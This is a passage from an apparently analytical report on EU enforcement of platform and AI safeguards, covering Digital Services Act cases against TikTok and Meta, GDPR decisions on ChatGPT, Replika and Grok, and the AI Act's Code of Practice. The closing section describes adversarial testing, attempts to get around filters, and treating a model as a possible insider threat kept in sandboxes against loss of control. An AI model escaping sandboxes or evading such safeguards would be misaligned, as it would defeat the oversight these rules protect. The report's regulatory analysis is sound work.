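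Temu has four months from the acceptance of the plan, until late February 2027, to produce an interim risk assessment for the six months to 30 November 2026. The Commission can then check the new method well before a full annual cycle has passed. But Temu has to write a candid account of its risks while it defends its mitigation measures in the other half of the case. Reporting that many illegal products still get through may strengthen the Commission's evidence against it, and the Commission can test a claim that few do with another round of mystery shopping.

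AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its own plan, which must cover mitigation as well as assessment. It therefore has to propose changes to how it moderates products and penalises sellers, and the Commission must decide whether those changes are sufficient. If AliExpress submitted the plan on the last day, that decision is due by about 20 December 2026.

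## TikTok and Meta: what the Commission says adequate mitigation would be

The goods at issue in the Temu and AliExpress cases were already illegal, so the Commission could test how well each company kept them off sale. With social networks, it often has to decide how far a company must change a lawful product that may harm its users. In 2026 it told TikTok and Meta which changes it had in mind, but only in preliminary findings, which the companies can still rebut.

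The table shows the status of the main Digital Services Act cases against TikTok and Meta in early December 2026. The Commission does not appear to have reached a final decision in any of the open cases.

| Company and subject | Preliminary findings | Position |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: archive of advertisements | May 2025 | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| TikTok: researchers' access to data | October 2025 | Open |
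| Meta: reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions | October 2025 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 |
| TikTok: addictive design | 6 February 2026 | Open |
| Meta: age checks for children under 13 | 29 April 2026 | Open |
| Meta: addictive design | 10 July 2026 | Open |
| TikTok: protection of minors | 24 July 2026 | Open |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" in its video feed | 6 November 2026 | Open |
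| Meta: scam advertisements | 3 December 2026 | Open |

### Infinite scroll and screen-time tools

In its February findings on TikTok, the Commission named four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a constant supply of new videos can shift users' brains into "autopilot mode", and research suggests this may lead to compulsive behaviour.

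The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess or mitigate this risk. In its risk assessment, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, both of which TikTok itself can measure.

TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission thought that the screen-time tools did little because users could easily dismiss them, and that parental controls depended on parents having the time and skill to set them up. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. It did not say how long a break should last, or whether "over time" meant phasing infinite scroll out or switching it off after someone had scrolled for a while.

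A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Ten months later, the Commission had announced neither a final decision nor any commitments from TikTok on this part of the case.

In July the Commission made nearly the same criticisms of Instagram and Facebook. Meta had switched on some time-management tools for teenagers by default, but the Commission objected that teenagers could easily dismiss these too. It also gave little weight to tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should disable autoplay and infinite scroll "by default" and make its recommendations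 "less engagement-oriented". These remedies are slightly more definite than those described in February. Disabling a feature by default is milder than banning it, since users could presumably turn it back on.

In both cases the Commission judged a tool by how much it changed people's use of the app. A company therefore gets little credit for offering a tool that few people use or most people dismiss.

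### Harm from videos that break no rules

The November findings concern TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user watches or likes, including videos about weight loss or sadness. Commission officials said they had deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's own rules. They analysed about 20,000 of these with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

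TikTok had introduced measures to vary the feed, but the Commission found that they did not reduce repetition enough. Pressing the "not interested" button might not help much either, because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on users' stated preferences, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

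TikTok's 2025 risk assessment shows why the two sides could disagree about whether a measure works. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok rated the risk to users' well-being as medium-high before mitigation and medium afterwards. Part of its evidence was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's measures to vary the feed apply to videos it permits, so the removals do not show whether those measures work. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerated.

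Isola argues that a safeguard should be judged by how often, and for how long, users still receive harmful sequences. TikTok could test this with dummy accounts that each watch the same ten sad videos, some with the safeguard and some without. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of the next 100 recommendations were on the same theme without the safeguard and 35 with it. The safeguard would then have little effect. If the number fell to 5, TikTok would have a much better defence. The Commission has not said what number would be low enough.

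### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The Commission's December findings against Meta are closer to the marketplace cases, because fraud is illegal. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. Many led to fraudulent websites that asked for payment details.

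The Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe this risk was. Meta had paid too little attention to tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. It had also failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and it gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

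Meta's own reports may be the most damaging evidence against it. Scam advertising remained a largely unchanged risk in its first four annual risk assessments, and the Commission concluded that Meta had failed to learn from experience. Capita similarly failed to fix a weakness that its testers kept reporting. A company that identifies the same risk every year has to explain why it didn't change its response, or why no better one was available.

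The Commission suggested that Meta:

- verify who is behind each advertisement
- let users easily report large numbers of suspected scams
- use the best available evidence on scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- exchange warnings with trusted outsiders, including banks
- give human reviewers enough training and resources
- detect scam advertisements effectively and act on them

These suggestions vary in how much they add to the law. Advertiser verification is a specific measure that an official could check. The last suggestion largely repeats the general duty, so Meta would still have to work out how much detection is enough.

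The Commission drew on public evidence, Meta's replies and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The consumer organisation behind the Temu complaint also supplied evidence, according to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta had only just received the findings, so it had not yet replied in full.

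### Two clicks to report illegal content

Three days before the scam findings, the Commission settled another part of the same proceedings. Every hosting service must give people an easy way to report illegal content, and online platforms must also let users contest moderation decisions. In October 2025 the Commission had provisionally found that Meta put unnecessary obstacles in users' way. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promised changes binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

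The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Meta will fill in some information automatically and let users choose a category such as fraud, so they no longer have to give a legal explanation. It will also remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. People who appeal against a moderation decision will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Telecompaper's *Meta makes flagging illegal content easier on Facebook, Instagram* notes that Meta avoided a fine on this part of the case.

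Anyone with a Facebook account can count the clicks needed to report content, but judging whether a screen-time break is "effective" requires knowing what users would have done without it. This helps to explain why the reporting case was easier to settle. Critics had faulted the AliExpress commitments, by comparison, for lacking measurable targets.

Precise commitments can still miss part of the problem. A two-click process will make it easier to report a single fraudulent advertisement, but the Commission also wants users to be able to report large numbers of scams. A platform could also have an excellent reporting tool and still leave most scams online.

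### Guidelines, audits and the Board's reports

The Commission can also explain what it expects before it brings a case. Article 35(3) of the Digital Services Act lets it publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation. It used this power in March 2024 to publish guidelines on elections, which recommended, among other things, that very large platforms set up dedicated election teams, label political advertisements and AI-generated content, and review their performance after the vote. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission expects a platform that departs from them to show that its own measures work equally well. NIS2 places a similar demand on cloud companies that leave out certain security measures.

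In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on a different provision, Article 28, which protects minors on platforms of almost every size. Eva Lievens, Vita Shala and Valerie Verdoodt point out in *Just One More Video…* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the guidelines closely anticipate the TikTok findings. Under the guidelines, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default, and always turn off notifications during core sleeping hours. They should not expose minors to endless scrolling or to notifications timed to win back their attention.

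The Commission's July 2025 guidelines gave TikTok and Meta fairly clear notice of what it wanted for children. The companies had less notice of what it wanted for adults, because the guidelines only encourage platforms to extend the same protection to everyone. They also had less notice before July 2025, which could matter if the Commission fines them for earlier conduct.

Independent audits are another possible source of a standard. Under Article 37, a very large platform must have an outside auditor check every year whether it complies with the Act. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it has not. But auditors face the same uncertainty as the companies. They can confirm that a screen-time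 tool exists much more easily than they can decide whether it reduces compulsive use enough. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, and the Commission can disagree with the auditor's opinion.

The European Board for Digital Services, in cooperation with the Commission, must also publish a yearly report on the most common systemic risks and the best practices for mitigating them. It published reports in November 2025 and July 2026. The first mainly collected risks and measures that platforms and others had described, without deciding whether any particular measure was adequate. A platform can learn from such a list what its competitors do, which in the terms of the Kalkar judgment is closer to the generally accepted rules of technology than to the state of the art.

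### Clarifying the duty or designing the product

Critics and supporters of the design cases disagree about whether the Commission is applying the law or adding to it. Julian Morgan criticizes the Commission in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to foresee what it required. The Digital Services Act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Morgan argues that platforms could not have worked out from the Act alone that they had to disable autoplay by default, and that the Commission should have published guidelines on systemic risk first.

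Morgan also sees the findings as a way to put pressure on companies. X was fined about 17 months after the corresponding preliminary findings, and an appeal can add years. A company that wants to avoid such a long process may offer to redesign its product, and no court would then decide whether the Commission could demand the change. Temu and AliExpress were fined after only 10 and 13 months, so the delay may be shorter than Morgan suggests. At the pace of these three cases, a decision on TikTok's design would come between December 2026 and July 2027.

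Article 35 of the Digital Services Act lists changes to a service's design and recommender systems among the possible mitigation measures. A recital also mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions, as Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri note in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). TikTok could therefore have foreseen that it had to study compulsive use, even if it could not have foreseen the remedy. The Commission's findings on risk assessment are thus easier to defend in court than those on mitigation.

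The Commission also presented the design changes it listed as examples. If TikTok could prove that another measure reduced compulsive use, the Commission would have to consider it. Each decision would then give other platforms a better idea of what mitigation is enough. But if the Commission rejected every alternative to disabling infinite scroll, it would in effect be enforcing a fixed rule that is not in the Digital Services Act.

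Whether a company had enough warning matters most when the Commission punishes past conduct. TikTok has a stronger objection to a large fine for its design in 2024 than to an order to change that design in 2027, because by 2027 it will have known the Commission's view for about a year. The Commission could reduce the fine for this reason, as it did for AliExpress because the law was new.

Neither side has a settled way to measure the harm. The Act does not define well-being, and the General Court, in a 2025 judgment on Amazon, declined to tie systemic risk to quantitative criteria, according to Morgan. Baranowska and Malgieri propose looking at how long people spend online, whether they lose track of time, when they use the app and how intense the content is. An authority would then ask whether this had damaged users' autonomy, health or social life. The proposal would give companies something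 to measure but sets no threshold for a breach.

More specific rules may follow. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law with nearly twenty new and fairly specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). One would let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The KIDS Act, proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Dittmer welcomes the TikTok case but wants binding design rules of this kind for the whole industry (*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, 2026).

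TikTok and Meta could cite these proposals as evidence that current law contains no such rules. The Commission could reply that it needs new legislation to reach smaller services, since Articles 34 and 35 bind only very large ones. As of mid-November, the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act, so for now the Commission has to rely on the general duty.

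## ChatGPT, Replika and Grok: data protection authorities on generative AI safeguards

National data protection authorities began acting against generative AI companies in early 2023, more than three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duty on the most capable models. They have since ruled on few safeguards. Most of their decisions depended on whether a company had a lawful reason to use people's data and had told them about it. An Italian court annulled the largest fine without considering whether OpenAI deserved it.

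### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without an establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante cited the breach and its doubts about the legal basis, transparency and age checks, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*. OpenAI then suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

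On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to:

- explain publicly how it used personal data to train its models
- let users and non-users object to that use, and correct or delete inaccurate data about them on request
- rely on consent or legitimate interests for training, instead of its contract with users
- ask people in Italy to confirm their age before they used the service again

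Legitimate interests is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can rely on it without asking for consent, unless people's interests and rights outweigh the company's.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an objection form and a button for users to confirm their age. A child could also press the button, but the Garante accepted it as a temporary measure. The Garante had given OpenAI until the end of September to introduce proper age verification, and had also ordered an information campaign in the Italian media.

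In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had given people too little information and had no age verification system. It also found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 data breach or run the public information campaign it had ordered.

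Only the finding on age verification concerned a safeguard in the ordinary sense, and because OpenAI had no age verification system, the Garante did not have to decide how well one worked. On the breach, it fined OpenAI for failing to report it and did not charge it with poor security under Article 32. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it started processing personal data, which it could establish without examining how OpenAI filtered its training data or ChatGPT's answers.

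OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period. A commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum also questioned the amount, which was not far below the €20 million Clearview AI had to pay for mass biometric surveillance. However, the commentator thought the findings were "difficult to contest on the merits".

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

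OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on the first ground, that the Garante had no power to make it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's DPC recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and so became the lead authority for its cross-border processing. The Garante adopted its decision almost nine months later.

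The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent the Irish authority only the documents on continuing infringements. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority when a company establishes itself in the EU. The EDPB had written that such questions arise "mainly" with continuing infringements. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the Garante read this as limiting the rule to continuing infringements, while the judge thought "mainly" showed that the EDPB had other infringements in mind as well.

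The judge also objected on practical grounds that if competence depended on whether an infringement had ended, an authority would have to investigate the merits to find out whether it was allowed to investigate them. Other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Dublin, which supported the judge's reading.

The rule is predictable, but it lets a company under investigation change its regulator at any time before the final decision. The court did not find that OpenAI had set up its subsidiary for that purpose. For the second time, after the Bulgarian tax agency case, a large fine fell on a procedural point and left nobody any wiser about what the law required. (The AI Act avoids this particular problem for the most capable models, because only the Commission enforces their duties.)

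ADVANT Nctm expect the DPC to take up the Italian allegations. It does not appear to have announced a decision on them.

### Replika's age checks and DeepSeek's refusal

The Garante examined the quality of a safeguard more closely in its case against Luka, the American company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023 it restricted the service in Italy because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka said that Replika was not for minors, but it had no means of keeping them out.

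Luka then introduced age checks. In April 2025, the Garante fined the company €5 million and found that the checks were still deficient. Users could change their date of birth after registering without another check. Those who entered an age below the limit had to wait before trying again, but they could avoid the wait by opening a private browsing window. The Garante also found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing by February 2023 and that its privacy notice was inadequate.

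Locking a date of birth after registration is a small change to the software, so Luka could hardly have blamed the expense. The Garante ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR but did not prescribe a method of checking age, such as inspecting identity documents or estimating age from a photograph. Other companies can learn from the decision that an age check must withstand an obvious attempt to evade it, but not how many children may still get through. Ireland's media regulator is now investigating a similar question because its staff were concerned that X may have implemented its age checks ineffectively (Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026)).

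The Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek without reaching the question of safeguards. In late January 2025 it asked the two companies responsible what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

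### What the EDPB expects of AI models

National regulators coordinated their investigations through an EDPB taskforce while OpenAI had no lead authority. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave only preliminary views, several of which concern safeguards.

The taskforce split ChatGPT's use of data into stages: collecting training data, preparing it, training, handling prompts and answers, and training again on the prompts. Collection worried it most, because OpenAI had gathered text from the web about people who had never used its service. The taskforce thought safeguards could tip the balance of interests in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI could define precisely what it collected, leave out sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. OpenAI would have to prove these measures worked, just as the Bulgarian tax agency had to prove its security was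 adequate.

The taskforce also said that OpenAI could not excuse an infringement by arguing that compliance was technically impossible, or use its terms of service to make users responsible for the personal data they typed in. A warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes would help users understand its answers, but would not by itself satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

In December 2024, at the DPC's request, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in general. The DPC had asked when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The answer matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so keeping or sharing an anonymous model would not in itself give a developer GDPR duties towards the people whose data was used to train it.

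The EDPB's test has two parts. The likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, whether on purpose or by accident. An authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It should expect evidence on:

- **Design:** which sources the developer chose, how it filtered them, and whether it used training methods that limit how much a model memorises
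- **Checks on the development process:** for example, audits or reviews of the code
- **Attacks:** how the model stood up to attempts to make it repeat its training data, or to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set
- **Records:** impact assessments, the data protection officer's advice and the test results

Suppose a bank trains a model on a million customer emails, and its testers recover four customers' account numbers in 10,000 attempts. The EDPB sets no figure for "insignificant", so the bank could not tell from the opinion alone whether it had passed. The bank's case would be stronger if only a few employees could use the model than if anyone could download it, because an outsider with a copy can try far more than 10,000 times.

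A developer that cannot document its claim may breach the accountability duty even if nobody has extracted anything. Meta was in a similar position when the DPC fined it €17 million for poor records.

A developer needs a legal basis if it used personal data to build the model or if the model is not anonymous. The EDPB assesses reliance on legitimate interests in three steps. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, such as developing a chatbot to help users. Second, the processing must be necessary, so a developer that could use less personal data should do so. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. Safeguards can allow processing that would otherwise fail this third step.

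The table gives some of the EDPB's examples.

| Stage | Measure | What it does for people |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from the web | Leave out sensitive sources and sites that object to scraping | Keeps the riskiest data out of the model |
| Preparing data | Replace names and other identifiers | Makes it harder to link what the model learns to a person |
| Before training | Allow time between collection and use, with an unconditional right to object | Lets people keep their data out |
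| Running the model | Filter outputs | Reduces the chance that the model repeats personal data |
| After a complaint | Try to remove or suppress what the model has memorised | Gives people some remedy after training |

Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigation in this balancing test. A developer therefore cannot rely on basic security or an ordinary privacy notice, though it might rely on a right to object that is wider than the legal one. The EDPB takes the same approach to calculating fines. This makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because someone must first decide how much an open-ended duty already required.

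If an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can order the developer to erase the data set or even the model. Authorities also expect a company that uses someone else's model to check whether the developer built it lawfully, and to check more thoroughly when the risk is higher.

The EDPB said in 2024 that it was preparing guidelines on more specific questions, including web scraping. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that AI training can be a legitimate interest. The change could settle some disputes about legal basis, but authorities would still have to weigh the safeguards. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its own supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, including its work on legal basis, data minimisation, children and common faults in documentation.

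### Meta's measures for training on public posts

Meta's plan to train AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU is the clearest case in which safeguards passed review. Meta postponed the plan in 2024 after the DPC raised concerns, then revised it. It gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, removed some identifying details, and filtered both the training data and the outputs.

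The DPC did not block the revised plan in May 2025, but it required Meta to report in October on how effective the measures were. Also in May, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused, holding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because its measures considerably reduced the effect on users.

The Cologne judges and the DPC both treated safeguards as a reason to let training go ahead, as the EDPB's opinion allows. But neither gave final approval. The judges decided in urgent proceedings, before anyone could examine the trained model, and the DPC left itself free to act later.

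### Grok and sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built and integrated into X, has provided a more direct test. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

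The table compares the two EU inquiries. They use different laws, and "Article 35" means something different in each.

| | Ireland's DPC | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Law | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Digital Services Act, mainly Articles 34 and 35 |
| Assessment before launch | Did X carry out a data protection impact assessment? | Did X send the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions? |
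| Safeguards | Did X build data protection into the design of the service? | Did X properly mitigate the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being? |
| Position in early December 2026 | No decision announced | No preliminary findings announced |

The Data Protection Commission (2026) is also asking whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data in this way. It could therefore find against X without assessing Grok's filters, since it is hard to imagine a lawful basis for digitally undressing a stranger. It did not name Article 32, although it left its list of provisions open. As with the scraped Facebook profiles, the design duty seems to fit better than Article 32, because Grok did what users asked.

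The Commission's inquiry is more directly about mitigation. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised". This gives it evidence of actual harm, which it did not mention when it fined Temu, but it still has to connect the images to something X failed to do.

The missing assessment may be the easiest part to prove. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle also examined how the companies and their services are connected, and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X could argue that Grok is a separate product that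 did not belong in the reports, but her conclusion seems right at least for the version that replied to users publicly on X, where the images also spread.

On mitigation, she cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. AliExpress was fined partly for having too few moderators, so staffing this low would be damaging if the Commission confirms it. X's response may also count against it. In mid-January 2026, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X could introduce this restriction within weeks of the outcry, so it could presumably have done so beforehand, as Meta could have with its password filter.

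Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual. The Commission took nine months to issue them for Temu and 15 for AliExpress. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences for material this plainly illegal, it will struggle with disputed harms such as addictive design.

The British ICO (2026) opened its own investigations into X and xAI in February. Since April 2025 the DPC has also been investigating whether X lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training on information that an AI agent called Grok Bot had collected about other people, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The request worked quickly, but like many of the DPC's dealings with AI companies, it produced no ruling on what the law required.

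EU lawmakers responded to the spread of such images by banning nudification systems in the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In a recital, the EU lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse.

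The duty to have adequate safeguards still leaves room for interpretation, but an authority can test compliance fairly directly by submitting the same kinds of request many times and counting the prohibited images. It must also try simple ways to get around the safeguards, since lawmakers expect providers to anticipate them. The ban does not apply to images Grok produced before December 2026, so the authorities have to judge those under the older laws.

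### Safeguards that passed, failed or escaped review

| Result | Safeguard | Who decided, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | ChatGPT's new notice, objection form and age button | Garante, 2023: enough to lift the restriction |
| Accepted | Meta's filters, removal of identifiers and objection form | Cologne court, 2025: urgent proceedings only |
| Inadequate | Replika's age checks | Garante, 2025: formal decision |
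| Inadequate, but annulled | ChatGPT's lack of age verification | Garante, 2024: Court of Rome annulled the decision without reviewing this point |
| Not tested | ChatGPT's security and its filters on data and answers | The Garante's case turned on other duties |
| Not tested | All of DeepSeek's safeguards | The companies denied that EU law applied |
| Under investigation | Grok's safeguards against sexualised images | DPC and Commission |

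Authorities have looked most closely at safeguards that a person can check by using the service, such as a registration page or an objection form. They have hardly examined the methods AI developers rely on most, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. To judge those methods, an authority has to attack the model repeatedly, and the developer may have changed it by the time the case ends. By contrast, an authority can establish that a company had no legal basis at launch from little more than its privacy policy and its answers to a few letters.

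This order is defensible under the GDPR, because good filters cannot make up for a missing legal basis. But it has left developers with little guidance on how often a filter may fail, and the EDPB's opinion does not give an acceptable failure rate either.

ChatGPT's safeguards may now also face review under the Digital Services Act. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Act's systemic-risk duties apply four months after a company is notified of its designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT is due around the end of 2026.

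## The AI Act's mitigation duty and its first enforcement steps

OpenAI's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act will cover ChatGPT as a search engine, but the AI Act regulates the models behind such services. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their most capable models, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce it, as Tech Policy Press reported. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

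### Which models are covered and what Article 55 requires

Most of the models that fall under Article 55 do so because their training exceeded the computing threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its size, abilities and number of users. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation. This matters for AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision.

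A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Taylor Wessing explains that the provider can still argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, and that the Commission must publish a list of the models that present such risks.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a listed model must:

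- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do something dangerous
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

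When enforcement began, the Commission named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the risks it had in mind (Fortune, 2026). The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess these risks and to look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

### The provider's framework and its test for acceptable risk

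The Code's Safety and Security chapter expands Article 55 into ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a framework that explains how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must give the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and must review the framework at least once a year.

For each main risk, the framework must set out risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger defined at least partly by what a model can do. One tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the provider plans for more dangerous models before building them. The framework also describes the safeguards the provider will need at each tier and estimates when the provider's models will reach the next one.

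The provider may then go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk that remain acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may improve later, or someone may get around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and assess the risk again.

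Suppose a provider defines three tiers of cyberattack capability. Models in the lowest tier can explain known weaknesses, those in the middle tier can carry out a simple attack unaided, and those in the highest tier can break into a well-defended organisation. The provider's new model is in the middle tier. The provider's framework requires models in that tier to have a filter that blocks 95% of requests for help with attacks. In tests, the filter blocks 97%. The provider may still have to improve it before release if the testers had only a week, since determined attackers will have months.

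The Code lets each provider set its own tiers, size of margin and acceptable level of risk, but the provider must justify these choices to the AI Office. This is sensible while the science is young and providers know their models best, but a provider can make the test easier by setting lenient tiers. The AI Office can reject a weak justification, though it would have to explain what a better one would look like.

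### Safety and security mitigations

The Code distinguishes between safety mitigations, which limit the harm a model can do, and security mitigations, which protect the model from theft or tampering. Its examples of safety mitigations include:

- removing dangerous material from the training data
- filtering what users ask and what the model answers
- training the model to refuse certain requests
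- giving access to a few users before releasing the model widely
- monitoring incidents that involve AI agents

A provider does not have to use all of these. Its safeguards must be appropriate, which includes withstanding deliberate attempts to defeat them, and must suit how it releases the model. For example, a filter on the provider's servers does not work on copies of the model that users download and run themselves.

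For security, the provider defines which attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include outside criminals and its own staff. The Code lists measures such as strong login checks, limits on who can access the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and tests by outside security specialists. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Cloud companies have similar flexibility under NIS2.

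The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat. The listed measures include running models in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from other systems. The events of summer 2026 made this one of the Code's most important provisions.

### How the Code defines its general terms

Unlike the GDPR and NIS2, the Code has a glossary that defines several of the general words on which its measures depend.

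| Term | Meaning in the Code | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Risk tiers, safety margins, safety and security mitigations |
| Best practice | The methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time | The definition of "appropriate" |
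| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | The framework and model evaluations |
| Proportionate | No glossary definition, but the preamble ties the depth of assessment, mitigation and documentation to the size of the risk | The whole chapter |

The Code's version of "state of the art" is more demanding than the EDPB's, which covers only technology already on the market. A signatory evaluating a model may also have to consider methods that exist only in research papers. This puts the Code closer to the strictest standard described in the Kalkar judgment.

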